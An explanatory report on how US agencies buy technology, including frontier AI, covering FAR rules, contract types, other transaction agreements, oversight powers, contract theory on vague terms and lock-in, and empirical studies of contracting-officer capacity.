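# Government contracting capacity and oversight failures in large technology procurement, and what they predict for frontier AI

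## How governments buy technology and who checks the purchase

In government procurement, public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. Their technology purchases range from laptops to weapons software and increasingly include artificial intelligence (AI). US federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. Agencies get much of this technology from companies, including frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The outcome of a purchase depends on the contract and the officials who manage it, as well as on the technology.

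The main rulebook for US federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is being rewritten. President Trump ordered the rewrite in April 2025, and most agencies have since worked from interim text. In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to make the changes permanent. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a note by the law firm Schwabe, lists proposed rules for twenty parts of the FAR, including those on competition, planning and market research. The interim text keeps the basic roles and contract types. Canada and the United Kingdom have their own rules but follow much the same sequence of steps, and each has a national auditor that reports to its parliament.

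### From need to closeout

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads scanned claims and sorts them by urgency. The office that handles claims first writes requirements, which state what the supplier must deliver and how well it must work. "Software that speeds up claims" would be a poor requirement because almost any product could meet it. A better one is "software that sends 95 percent of the claims in a test set to the right queue," because an official can run the test and refuse the product if it fails.

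Next, staff do market research to find out who sells such software, what it costs, and whether a government-wide contract already covers it. The agency then publishes a solicitation, which sets out the requirements, the proposed terms and the factors officials will use to judge bids. Companies bid, officials evaluate the bids and negotiate, and the agency signs with the winner.

After the contract is signed, officials check deliveries, approve invoices, negotiate changes and decide whether to renew. They then close out the contract by settling the last bills and releasing unspent money. Checks on AI are harder to finish because a model that passed its test at delivery can later become less reliable, which is called model drift.

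Three officials share most of this work. One is the contracting officer. Under the rewritten opening part of the FAR, which the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025) reproduces, only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. Before signing, they must make sure that the contract complies with the law and that money is available. Afterwards, they are responsible for compliance with its terms. They are also supposed to seek advice from specialists in fields such as law, engineering and information security.

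The contracting officer's representative usually comes from the office that uses the product. This person checks the supplier's work and advises the contracting officer whether to accept it, but cannot change the price, quantity or deadline. The program manager runs the wider project, with its budget, schedule and users, and often depends on several contracts. A program manager who wants a supplier to do something new has to persuade the contracting officer to change the contract.

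This division stops an enthusiastic manager from promising a supplier more work in a meeting, but it also splits up the knowledge needed to oversee the contract. The contracting officer may know the contract well but little about the software. The representative knows how claims work but may never have tested an AI model. Unless one of them can call on an engineer, the agency may have to accept the supplier's account of how well the product performs.

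### Contract types

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it bears any overrun and keeps any savings. The rewritten rules on contract types, published as *FAR Overhaul*, recommend this type when the agency has "clearly defined functional or detailed specifications" and can establish a fair price at the outset.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs, usually plus a fee, and so takes on more of the risk. Agencies use it for work that nobody can price reliably in advance, such as early research. Officials who choose it must explain why in writing and assess whether the government has adequate resources to plan, award and manage it. The rules forbid a fee calculated as a percentage of cost, because the supplier would then earn more by spending more.

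An agency can agree to a fixed price without defining the result. A firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract pays a set sum for a set amount of work on a task that officials can describe only in general terms, regardless of what the work achieves. The rules also require less paperwork for most firm-fixed-price purchases outside major systems and research. An agency that buys an ordinary AI subscription at a firm fixed price does not have to record, under these rules, whether it has the staff to manage it.

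Agencies use indefinite-quantity contracts when they know roughly what they will need, but not how much or when. The contract sets the terms and a minimum and maximum purchase, and the agency buys by placing orders, called task orders when they are for services. Many contracts also contain options, which give the government the right, but not the obligation, to buy more or extend the contract on terms already agreed. A "five-year contract" is therefore often a one-year contract with four option years. The agency can leave at each option date, provided that someone has checked the work by then and the agency has an alternative.

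### Why a $200 million ceiling is not $200 million spent

A contract's ceiling is the most an agency may spend under it. The agency "obligates" money when it takes on a legal duty to pay, and pays once the supplier has done the work and sent a bill.

Suppose the benefits agency signs an indefinite-quantity contract with a $200 million ceiling, one base year and four option years. It commits $2 million at signing and another $10 million in orders during the base year. It then exercises the first option, orders $15 million more, and declines the second option. The supplier completes $25 million of the work, and the agency cancels the remaining $2 million of orders.

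| Date | Ceiling | Committed in total | Paid in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $200 million | $2 million | $0 |
| End of base year | $200 million | $12 million | $9 million |
| End of first option year | $200 million | $27 million | $22 million |
| Closeout | $200 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The supplier has received 12.5 percent of the figure in the press release. Officials must still use the full figure to work out which dollar thresholds apply to the purchase, because the rewritten rules that the Department of Energy reproduces require them to count every option and the full ceiling price.

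Real awards show similar gaps. The Pentagon valued its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI at $200 million but committed $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at the time of award, according to the notice reproduced by HigherGov, a database of federal awards. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that many large Pentagon technology contracts guarantee only a small part of the headline sum and leave the rest to options that the department may never exercise. The Army's deal with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The Army later cut the program back and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). A small first commitment does not show that later spending will be small, which can be determined only from the record of orders and payments.

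### One supplier or several

A sole-source award goes to one supplier without competition. The agency normally has to justify it in writing, for example by explaining that only one company can do the work, and larger awards need approval from more senior officials. Congress loosened this control for defense in the fiscal 2026 defense policy act, which raised the approval limit from $10 million to $100 million, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*, a law firm summary.

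Sole-source awards and competed awards to one winner are both single-vendor awards. Several companies bid for a competed award, but once the agency has signed, its position can look much the same as after a sole-source award. The losing bidders move on to other work, and the agency negotiates every later change with the company that already runs its system.

An agency can instead award indefinite-quantity contracts to several winners and let them compete for each order. *Subpart 16.5* (2026) of the FAR establishes a preference for this arrangement. Contracting officers must give every winner a fair opportunity to be considered for each order unless an exception applies.

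The word "competitive" in an announcement can therefore describe very different situations. Several parallel agreements, such as those that four AI developers held with the Pentagon by July 2025, give the buyer alternatives, but the suppliers compete for specific work only if officials arrange it. Competition can also stop after an early stage. The 2026 defense act widened the Pentagon's power to award follow-on production contracts without competition if it had held a competition for the original award, as Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, another law firm summary, explains.

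### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a legally binding agreement for research, prototypes or follow-on production that is generally outside the FAR. It is not legally a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Congress authorized the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to use OTAs in 1989, and later extended that authority to the whole Defense Department and to production. The department's commitments through prototype and production OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for projects on the department's software acquisition pathway.

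The governing statute, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, allows a prototype OTA only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
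- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify it.

These conditions are less restrictive than they sound. GAO lists Microsoft and AstraZeneca among the nontraditional contractors that received the most OTA money. The legal definition of a prototype project also includes a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes, so a chatbot already on sale could qualify.

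Officials called agreements officers negotiate the terms of other transaction agreements (OTAs) instead of using standard clauses. This helps the Pentagon attract companies that would refuse to build a government-style cost accounting system, and it lets officials work out the text with a supplier in real time. Most of the projects GAO examined reportedly saved time, although the department's own guide describes it as a myth that OTAs are always faster.

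This freedom means that an OTA can lack protections found in a standard contract. Under a FAR contract the government can end the deal on its own initiative and the supplier generally cannot, while some OTAs let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent. Officials also told GAO that standard contracts gave them more insight into costs and made it easier to bring in auditors. Ten of the 18 weapons projects in GAO's sample had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production. The sample does not represent all OTAs, but it suggests that many experienced buyers want the standard protections back once more money is involved. Buyers do not have to switch. If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype, it may give them the production work under an OTA without a new competition.

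### Who can see and compel what

GAO audits agencies on behalf of Congress. It can examine agency files, interview officials and publish what it finds, but its audit recommendations are not binding. Its access to a supplier's own records is narrower, and an OTA can narrow it further, though GAO keeps its access to the agency's files. Under the U.S. Code, an OTA that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let GAO examine the records of the companies involved. The requirement does not apply to a company that made no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year, which may well describe the newcomers that OTAs are meant to attract. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement by notifying Congress and GAO, with reasons, before the agreement begins.

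An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, inspectors general can see the agency's records, subpoena documents from companies, and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot cancel a contract or force the agency to follow their advice. An OTA leaves these powers in place but can make their work harder, since a subpoena for detailed cost accounts achieves little if the agreement never required the company to keep them.

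A bid protest starts only when a disappointed company files one. A timely protest to GAO usually halts the award or the work while GAO decides whether the agency broke the rules. If so, GAO recommends a remedy, which agencies nearly always accept. A company can also go to the US Court of Federal Claims, which can order the agency to stop. Either way, the company can challenge how the agency chose the supplier, but not the quality of the supplier's later work.

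This check weakens most clearly under an OTA. GAO cannot hear protests against OTA awards, and PubKGroup's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a bidder who learned this when it tried to protest one. It is less settled whether courts can hear them. In *Raytheon v. United States*, a February 2025 ruling, a judge of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims called that court "the de facto forum" for OTA protests, with limited exceptions. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that earlier rulings had depended on the facts of each case, and that a firm answer would have to come from Congress or the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court. More than a year after the ruling, McCarty's *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (2026) still described a legal gray zone. A company that wants to challenge an OTA may therefore first have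 to argue over whether anyone has the authority to hear its case.

Congressional committees have the widest powers. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, ask GAO for an audit, and write laws and budgets that end a program. But they first need to know that a purchase deserves attention, and the Pentagon has to alert them to a prototype OTA only if the deal is large enough. After amendments in December 2024, the U.S. Code required 30 days' written notice to the defense committees before the Pentagon entered a prototype OTA with an expected cost above $500 million. Between $100 million and $500 million, a written determination inside the department was enough, so an agreement with a $200 million ceiling required no advance notice to Congress under this provision. For follow-on production above $100 million, the department had to notify the committees when it used the authority.

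Congress also receives an annual report on OTAs, but its quality has been poor. GAO checked 48 entries that the Pentagon had listed as follow-on production contracts under the FAR for fiscal 2023 and found that only seven were correctly labeled.

### Three conditions

Disputes over large technology purchases repeatedly concern vague multiyear terms, single-vendor awards and buyers' weak contracting capacity, any of which can occur without the others.

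A contract has *vague multiyear terms* if it can run for more than a year, including options, and its requirements don't let an official determine whether the supplier has delivered. A five-year contract with measurable requirements does not meet this definition. The early contracts for Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, are an example of vague requirements. Officials told GAO that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables because those contracts lacked clear requirements.

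A *single-vendor award* gives a contract to one supplier, with or without competition beforehand. It can lead to vendor lock-in, where an agency depends on a supplier because leaving would cost too much or take too long. But an agency with a single supplier may be able to switch easily if it owns its data and rivals sell a close substitute.

*Weak buyer capacity* means that the officials who write, negotiate and manage contracts are too few for a purchase, or lack the skill, time or technical support it requires. A team large enough to buy laptops may be too small to buy an AI system that needs repeated testing. OTAs require more of officials, because agreements officers must decide for themselves which protections to include. One part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production OTAs because it lacked officials experienced enough to handle them.

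## What contract theory predicts about vague terms and single suppliers

Economists study vague terms and dependence on one supplier through the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if its terms don't cover every situation that may arise. Every contract for a large technology system is incomplete, because nobody can list all those situations in advance. Suppose the benefits agency has bought its claims-sorting software, and a year later Congress creates a new benefit with its own form. The contract doesn't cover that form, so someone has to decide who will adapt the software, how soon and at what price.

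Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, call the power to make decisions the contract does not cover "residual control rights" and give it to whoever owns the asset. When an agency buys access to commercial software or an AI model, the owner is usually the supplier, which can replace the support team or retire an old version without asking unless the contract forbids it. If the agency wants something the contract does not cover, it has to negotiate, and the result depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. An agency with other suppliers can leave, but one whose staff use the product all day has much less bargaining power, especially if it is the one that has changed its mind. Hart and colleagues argue on these grounds against contracting out foreign policy, since the government would have to pay the contractor again after every change in policy.

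### Fixed price or cost-plus

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, treat gaps in a contract as partly the buyer's choice. A fuller design costs money to write, and a buyer who stops early accepts a higher chance that the plan will have to change. Their model draws on private construction, where drawings can prove unworkable on site and the ground can differ from the survey. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder has a strong reason to hold down costs but will not do extra work without extra pay, so each change has to be negotiated. Under a cost-plus (cost-reimbursement) contract, the builder can bill for the change and carry on, but it has little reason to economize.

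Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, restate the model with a handful of quantities, and a simple rule follows from them. For a given design, a fixed price is better for the buyer when:

*cost saved by the stronger incentive > chance of a change × extra value lost by renegotiating it*

Suppose a fixed price makes the work $1 million cheaper, but an unplanned change would lose the agency $4 million more under a fixed price than under cost-plus. The fixed price is then better only if the chance of such a change is below 25 percent. The chance is safely below that for an order of laptops, but may well be above it for a new AI system, whose users do not yet know what they will want from it. Each further page of design also costs more for a complex system, so buyers leave more out and changes become more likely. Bajari and Tadelis therefore conclude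 that fixed prices suit simple projects and cost-plus suits complex ones.

Under this rule, a vague fixed-price contract is a poor choice for a complex system, because the supplier gains by doing as little as the wording allows and the agency has to bargain over every correction.

### Cost cuts that break no rule

The supplier can also save money in ways that harm the service without breaching the contract. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a contractor chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs and how much into improving quality. Both sides can see the results, but neither can prove them to a court, so an enforceable contract cannot cover them.

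Suppose a supplier can spend $1 million on cutting costs, which lowers its running costs by $4 million and does $1 million of damage to the service. It can instead spend $4 million, which saves $8 million and does $4 million of damage. After subtracting the spending and the damage, the first option leaves the supplier and the agency $2 million better off in total, and the second leaves them no better off. The supplier still prefers the second, which earns it $4 million after its spending instead of $3 million, because the agency bears the damage.

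By contrast, the supplier invests too little in improvements. It gets paid for an unplanned improvement only if the agency agrees to a new price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The supplier therefore bears the whole cost of its effort but gets only half the benefit.

Hart and colleagues apply their theory mainly to private prisons. A company called Esmor won a contract to run an immigration detention center in New Jersey by bidding far below a competitor, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers Esmor should hire, but the wording still let it employ former warehouse guards. Esmor also gave guards less training than the contract required, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the terms. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.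 This is one case, and Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence on prison quality, but it shows separate failures in how the contract was worded and how the government enforced it.

The theory supports contracting out in some cases. Hart and colleagues compare contractors with government employees, who have weaker incentives to cut costs or make improvements. In their model, contractors always cost less, but the quality of their work may be higher or lower. They think private companies should make weapons, because a buyer can write much of a weapon's quality into performance requirements. The case for contracting out is therefore weaker when the contract can specify less of what the buyer cares about. An agency can test whether software sorts claims correctly, but it is much harder to specify what a general-purpose AI assistant should do for thousands of employees with different jobs.

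### Suppliers work on what the buyer measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that more measurement, an obvious remedy, can backfire. In its model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task draws attention away from the rest. The paper's leading example is teachers paid according to students' test scores, who may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

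In their model, the best bonus for one task gets smaller as the other tasks get harder to measure. In some cases the employer does best with flat pay, even when it can measure one task well. This suggests a problem with the requirement that the claims software send 95 percent of a test set to the right queue. A supplier whose payment depends on that result has good reason to tune the product to claims like those in the test. Rare claims, security fixes and help for confused staff will get less attention.

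An agency can respond by drawing new test claims each time, tying less of the payment to the score, or limiting what the supplier may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions can substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to judge, which is one reason employers restrict private business during working hours. A ban on changing the model without notice would work similarly. Their model describes an individual worker. A company with a reputation to protect may behave better, but only if future customers find out how it behaved.

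### The price of renewal

A supplier can profit from the end of a contract as well as from gaps in it. Hold-up occurs when one side invests in a relationship and the other uses the resulting dependence to demand better terms. In technology, the usual cause is switching costs, which arise when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). Data connections, staff training and security approvals can all be such investments.

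*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) starts from a model in which sellers cannot commit to future prices. At renewal, the incumbent can charge as much as a rival would, plus the customer's cost of switching. Sellers foresee this, so they discount the first contract to win the profitable renewal.

Suppose any supplier can run the benefits agency's system for $10 million per three-year term, including a normal profit. One company wins the first term by charging $4 million. The agency then connects the product to its case files, rewrites its procedures and trains its staff, and by the end of the term switching to another product would cost $12 million. A rival offers to take over for $10 million, so switching would cost the agency $22 million in total, and the incumbent can charge just under that for the second term. The agency therefore pays just under $26 million over the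 two terms for a service that costs $20 million to provide.

The agency could instead keep a second supplier ready by storing its data in a format that both products can read, sending a small share of claims through the rival product, and repeating its acceptance tests on both. These steps cost $3 million and reduce the cost of switching suppliers to $2 million, so the incumbent can charge only $12 million at renewal. But a supplier that expects less from the renewal will offer a smaller discount at the start. In this example, the discount is half of the extra profit the supplier expects to make later, so it shrinks from $6 million to $1 million.

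| | No second supplier | Second supplier kept ready |
|---|---|---|
| First term | $4 million | $9 million |
| Keeping the second supplier ready | $0 | $3 million |
| Renewal | $22 million | $12 million |
| Total | $26 million | $24 million |

The second supplier saves the agency $2 million. More generally, it is worth its cost when:

*share of the later markup that suppliers keep × reduction in switching cost > cost of keeping the second supplier ready*

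In the example, half of $10 million is $5 million, so the agency should pay up to $5 million to keep the second supplier ready.

The result depends heavily on how much of the later markup the supplier returns as an initial discount. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, the supplier returns all of it, so the customer pays $20 million in total with or without lock-in, and a second supplier is a waste of money. The incumbent would then have to pay the agency $2 million to take the product for the first term. Farrell and Klemperer give several reasons why sellers in real markets rarely return the full markup. Very low introductory prices attract customers who will leave when the offer ends, and sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of discounts. At the other extreme, if the supplier has already signed at $4 million without expecting the agency to arrange an alternative,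 the agency keeps the discount and the second supplier saves it $7 million.

The $22 million renewal price is also an upper limit. The incumbent could charge that much only if it knew the agency's switching cost and could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two sides split the gain from renewing equally, as Hart and colleagues assume in their model, the price would be $16 million. Greenstein (1993), cited by Farrell and Klemperer, studied federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s and found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after other factors were taken into account. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the agencies overpaid.

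An agency that fixes the renewal price in the first contract, for example through option years, solves only part of the problem. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices. A supplier held to $10 million could answer support calls slowly or leave the agency on an old model. A price cap therefore protects the agency only as far as the contract's requirements describe the quality it is paying for.

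The second supplier is also useful if the incumbent withdraws or fails. The agency would then pay the rival $10 million plus its switching cost, which is $12 million without preparation and $2 million with it. Preparation would probably also shorten the interruption.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can earn more by committing itself to later competition if its customers face large set-up costs. Customers hold back from a product that may become expensive once they depend on it, and the prospect of a competitor reassures them. A supplier may therefore have reason to agree when an agency asks for a way out of the contract. The agency should ask before signing, while it can still choose another supplier. The same applies to near-free introductory offers of AI products, whose full cost depends on what happens at renewal.

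### When flexible terms are right

A longer contract is not always better for the agency. If officials write detailed requirements before anyone understands a product, they may specify the wrong product, and the agency then has to pay to change the requirements. The design model implies that another page of requirements is worth writing only if it costs less than the problems it is likely to prevent. For a new product, that page is expensive because officials have to guess, and it may prevent very few problems.

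Private buyers often act as if they accept this reasoning. Bajari and colleagues report that owners of private non-residential buildings in Northern California negotiated 44 percent of their projects from 1995 to 2000 and put only 18 percent out to open bidding. Public owners in the same data used competitive bidding for 97 percent. Bajari and colleagues argue that buyers learn little from sealed bids except the price, while negotiation lets the contractor help improve the design. The comparison is a limited guide to technology, since the owner of a finished office building rarely has to go back to the same builder to keep it running.

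The argument also requires renegotiation to be cheap, and it may not be. *Auctions versus negotiations*, a later theoretical article, cites an estimate by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) that renegotiating California highway contracts cost between 55 cents and about two dollars for every dollar of change. Software can be easier to alter than a road, but any qualified contractor can do roadwork, while the supplier of a model may be the only one able to alter it.

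Flexible terms therefore demand a lot from the buyer. The model of Hart and colleagues assumes that the government can see when quality falls, even if it cannot prove it in court. An agency without engineers may not notice, and then it won't object or negotiate. Under a cost-plus contract, someone has to judge whether the billed hours were necessary. The contracting officer has to be available to approve changes quickly, and the agency needs a realistic alternative to the supplier, or each renegotiation becomes an opportunity for hold-up. The agency also has to be willing to use its powers, since having immigration service officials working inside the Esmor facility was not enough.

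Overworked agencies may be especially tempted to use vague terms, even though they are poorly equipped to manage them. Leaving requirements open saves time at first, but the agency has to settle them later, when the supplier is in a stronger position.

### Four predictions

The theory leads to four predictions that purchasing records can test:

1. *Cost.* For similar work, the price should grow more after signing when requirements are vague than when they are precise. The difference should be largest for complex systems bought at a fixed price and small for simple goods.
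2. *Quality.* Quality should fall first where nobody measures it, while the supplier continues to meet its measured targets. If both decline together, the likelier explanation is a supplier that cannot do the work.
3. *Renewal price.* Incumbents should charge more at renewal when leaving is expensive, and less when a second supplier is ready. A fair test has to count the whole life of the purchase, because a high renewal price may only repay an early discount.
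4. *Buyer capacity.* Skilled and well-staffed buyers should get better results than weak ones, and the gap should be wider under flexible terms than under precise ones. If strong buyers do just as badly with vague contracts, hiring more staff will not solve the problem, and agencies should write tighter requirements or not sign at all.

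## What statistical studies of procurement find

Researchers can test these predictions with purchasing records, but simple comparisons mislead because agencies tend to give the hardest purchases to the strongest offices. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020), staff at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated the work of their own units higher than staff at any other US agency in the data, and staff at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice gave the lowest ratings. Yet contracts at NASA and the nuclear regulator ran further over budget and schedule, most likely because those two agencies buy more difficult things.

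Economists therefore look for events, called instruments, that change an office's staff for reasons unrelated to what it is buying. Suppose the benefits agency loses three experienced contracting officers in one year because they happen to reach pension age. Its purchases that year are no harder than usual, so if its contracts get worse, the loss of staff is the likely cause. The method fails if the event is linked to the contracts in some other way, such as when officers leave because they see a difficult purchase coming.

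### Overloaded offices write weaker contracts

Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, used retirements as the instrument for workload in 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. Busier offices awarded fewer contracts through open competition, used fewer firm fixed prices and faced a higher risk of renegotiation. An earlier report on the same research, by Warren and Huff (2012), in *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, shows how large the effects are. With 10 percent more contracting staff, an office's contracts would change as follows:

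| Outcome | Usual level | Estimated change | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all bidders | 43 percent | up 4 points | Yes |
| Ended early by termination | under 1 percent | down 0.4 points | Yes |
| Service contract later modified | 43 percent | down 2.5 points | Marginally |
| Firm fixed price | 85 percent | up 1 point | No |
| Final amount committed | $2.4 million | down 2 to 4 percent | No |

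The effect on terminations is large enough to remove about half of them, but the effect on cost is much less certain. Warren's published abstract lists higher costs among the results of a heavy workload, but in the 2012 report the estimate that uses retirements is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Warren and Huff calculate that 10 percent more staff would save an average agency about $15.5 million over 11 years after paying the extra salaries. That figure depends on the same uncertain estimate.

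Warren and Huff also examined 4.6 million Pentagon contracts from 32 offices. Retirements even out from year to year in such large offices, so they could not serve as an instrument, and the Pentagon results are only correlations. Most match the civilian results, but busier Pentagon offices used more firm-fixed-price contracts instead of fewer, and Warren and Huff could not explain why. If those contracts were also vague, the busy offices were choosing the combination that Bajari and Tadelis warn against in their design model.

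The civilian results cover only stand-alone contracts. They leave out orders under existing umbrella contracts, a common way to buy commercial software.

### Skill and cooperation inside the office

An office can have enough people and still work badly. Decarolis and colleagues measured the quality of 96 federal bureaus with a government-wide staff survey, which asks employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work. They matched the answers to 122,533 completed contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015. Half of these contracts were worth less than $87,000 at signing, and about half finished on time and on budget. Overruns and delays on the rest raised the average cost from about $532,000 to $892,000 and the average duration from 244 days to 486.

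Decarolis and colleagues estimate that a bureau one standard deviation more competent than another has 23 percent less delay, 29 percent lower cost overruns and about half as many renegotiations. They used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff as an instrument for a bureau's competence. If every bureau matched one of NASA's research centers, which ranks in the top tenth for competence, overruns would fall by $2.6 billion a year.

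These estimates are about ten times as large as those from a simple comparison. Part of the gap is expected, since NASA looks worse in the simple comparison because it buys difficult things, but a flawed instrument could also produce the gap. A death may delay a contract just because nobody is there to approve the next step, and the method would then attribute the effect of the vacancy to competence. The survey is also an imprecise measure, because an average bureau in the data has about 4,000 managers and other office staff, most of whom presumably never handle a contract.

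Decarolis and colleagues found what they consider only suggestive evidence that cooperation among employees matters more to a bureau's competence than skills or incentives do. This fits the way agencies oversee contracts, with the necessary knowledge split among several people.

### Research contracts need more attention

Workload should matter most when officials cannot describe the result in advance, as in research. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2023), in *Bureaucratic Frictions and Innovation Procurement*, tested this on 1,970 contracts, worth $9.6 billion, that the Air Force Research Laboratory signed in fiscal years 2005 to 2012. They counted a contract as successful if it led to a patent, which about 9 percent did.

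Giuffrida and Raiteri used postponed retirements as their instrument. A manager who expects five people to retire will hire replacements, and if only two leave, the office has more staff than planned. They also compared each contracting officer's busier and quieter years, so differences in talent between officers do not explain the result. One additional officer, an increase of about 3 percent, raised the chance that a contract would produce a patent by 2.5 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average. If every office had been as overloaded as the busiest one, contracts would have been about half as likely to produce a patent.

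Busy officers also gave companies less time to prepare proposals. Small and inexperienced suppliers did worse as a result, while large and experienced ones produced as many patents as before. Giuffrida and Raiteri suggest that newcomers depend on officers to explain what the government wants, and that overloaded officers have no time for this.

The simple comparison shows no clear effect of workload, so the finding depends on the instrument. The finding also doesn't show what a newly hired officer would achieve, because the extra officer in this research is an experienced one who stayed on. Patents are also a poor measure of whether the Air Force used the result. Giuffrida and Raiteri's second measure of success was follow-on research contracts awarded without competition, which became more likely when workloads fell. They treat such a contract as a sign that the buyer was satisfied, but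 it could equally be the start of lock-in.

*Buyer's Role in Innovation Procurement* (2021), a study of military contracts, found that a 1 percent increase in the share of relevant officials who died reduced patents per contract by 32.3 percent. Deaths in the six months before the award accounted for the effect, which suggests that, at least for research, capacity matters more when an agency designs a contract and selects a contractor than when it later monitors the work. This may not hold for AI software that an agency has to keep testing after delivery.

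### Money that expires in September

Most US agencies lose any money they have not committed by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal contract spending in the last week of the year is 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. It also found that IT projects bought at the end of the year received substantially lower quality ratings. In the 2013 version of the paper, these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central rating.

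One federal agency could carry unspent IT money into the next year, and it showed neither the September rush nor the drop in quality. This is evidence that the deadline causes both, although it comes from a single agency. It doesn't show whether officials have too little time to write good contracts in September or buy things they had already rejected in March because the money would otherwise expire. More staff would help with the first problem, but the second calls for a change in budget rules.

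### When more bidders help

US agencies often buy technology with little competition. Karam Kang, who co-wrote a study of federal IT and telecommunications contracts, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Almost Half of Government Contracts Have No Competition?* that about 45 percent of them drew only one bid. Even when any company could bid, the median was two bids, Kang said in Federal News Network's *Researchers at CMU say federal procurement could be more competitive*.

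Kang and Miller's *Winning by Default* suggests that agencies lose less from having only one bidder than one might expect. An official who negotiates well can push a single seller's price down toward its cost, which leaves a rival little room to undercut it. Sellers also tend to have similar costs for the same kind of project, so a longer search seldom turns up a much cheaper one. These conclusions come from fitting a bargaining model to contract data, not from studying an event that changed the number of bidders. They also depend on the buyer's skill, since a weak negotiator would gain more from a second bidder. Yet Warren's results imply that the most overloaded offices are the least likely to hold an open competition.

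Advertising rules provide a more direct test, because federal agencies must advertise purchases above certain dollar thresholds, and purchases just above a threshold are otherwise much like those just below it. Advertising a contract lowers its price at award by about 6 percent, but raises the probability of a cost overrun by 7 percent and of a delay by 8 percent. These problems occur in services and complex purchases, not in simple goods. A plausible reason is that open bidding attracts companies the agency does not know, and some of them win by promising more than they can deliver. Adjusting the rules to allow for this would save about 2 percent of spending, so the finding supports checking bidders more carefully rather than abandoning competition. These estimates apply most directly to purchases near the thresholds, which are far smaller than a major software system.

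As US defense contractors merged, the five largest increased their share of Pentagon contract dollars from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to the NBER research summary *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2018) found that this concentration led the Pentagon to award more money without competition or after a single bid, and to use more cost-plus contracts. It found no evidence that the concentration significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems.

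Carril and Duggan infer that the Pentagon kept prices down because it was often the only customer. They did not observe this bargaining power directly, and their failure to detect higher costs does not prove that costs stayed level. If they are right, the government would have much less bargaining power over commercial AI suppliers, which have many other customers and can do without its business.

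This evidence concerns competition before an award or the number of firms in an industry, and does not measure how much more an incumbent charges at renewal because the agency cannot easily leave.

### Open topics and tight specifications

Vague requirements are not always harmful. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied an Air Force program that funds research by small businesses. From 2018 the program ran conventional competitions, in which the Air Force named the product it wanted, alongside open ones, in which companies proposed their own ideas. The study found that the open competitions produced better results.

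In the 2022 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues compared companies that barely won with companies that barely lost the same competition. These companies are probably very similar, so later differences between them should come mostly from the award itself. Winning an open award increased both commercial innovation and the military's use of the company's technology. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on new technology but created more lock-in to the program. According to the 2021 version, this means that winners of conventional awards became more likely to win further defense awards from the same small-business program.

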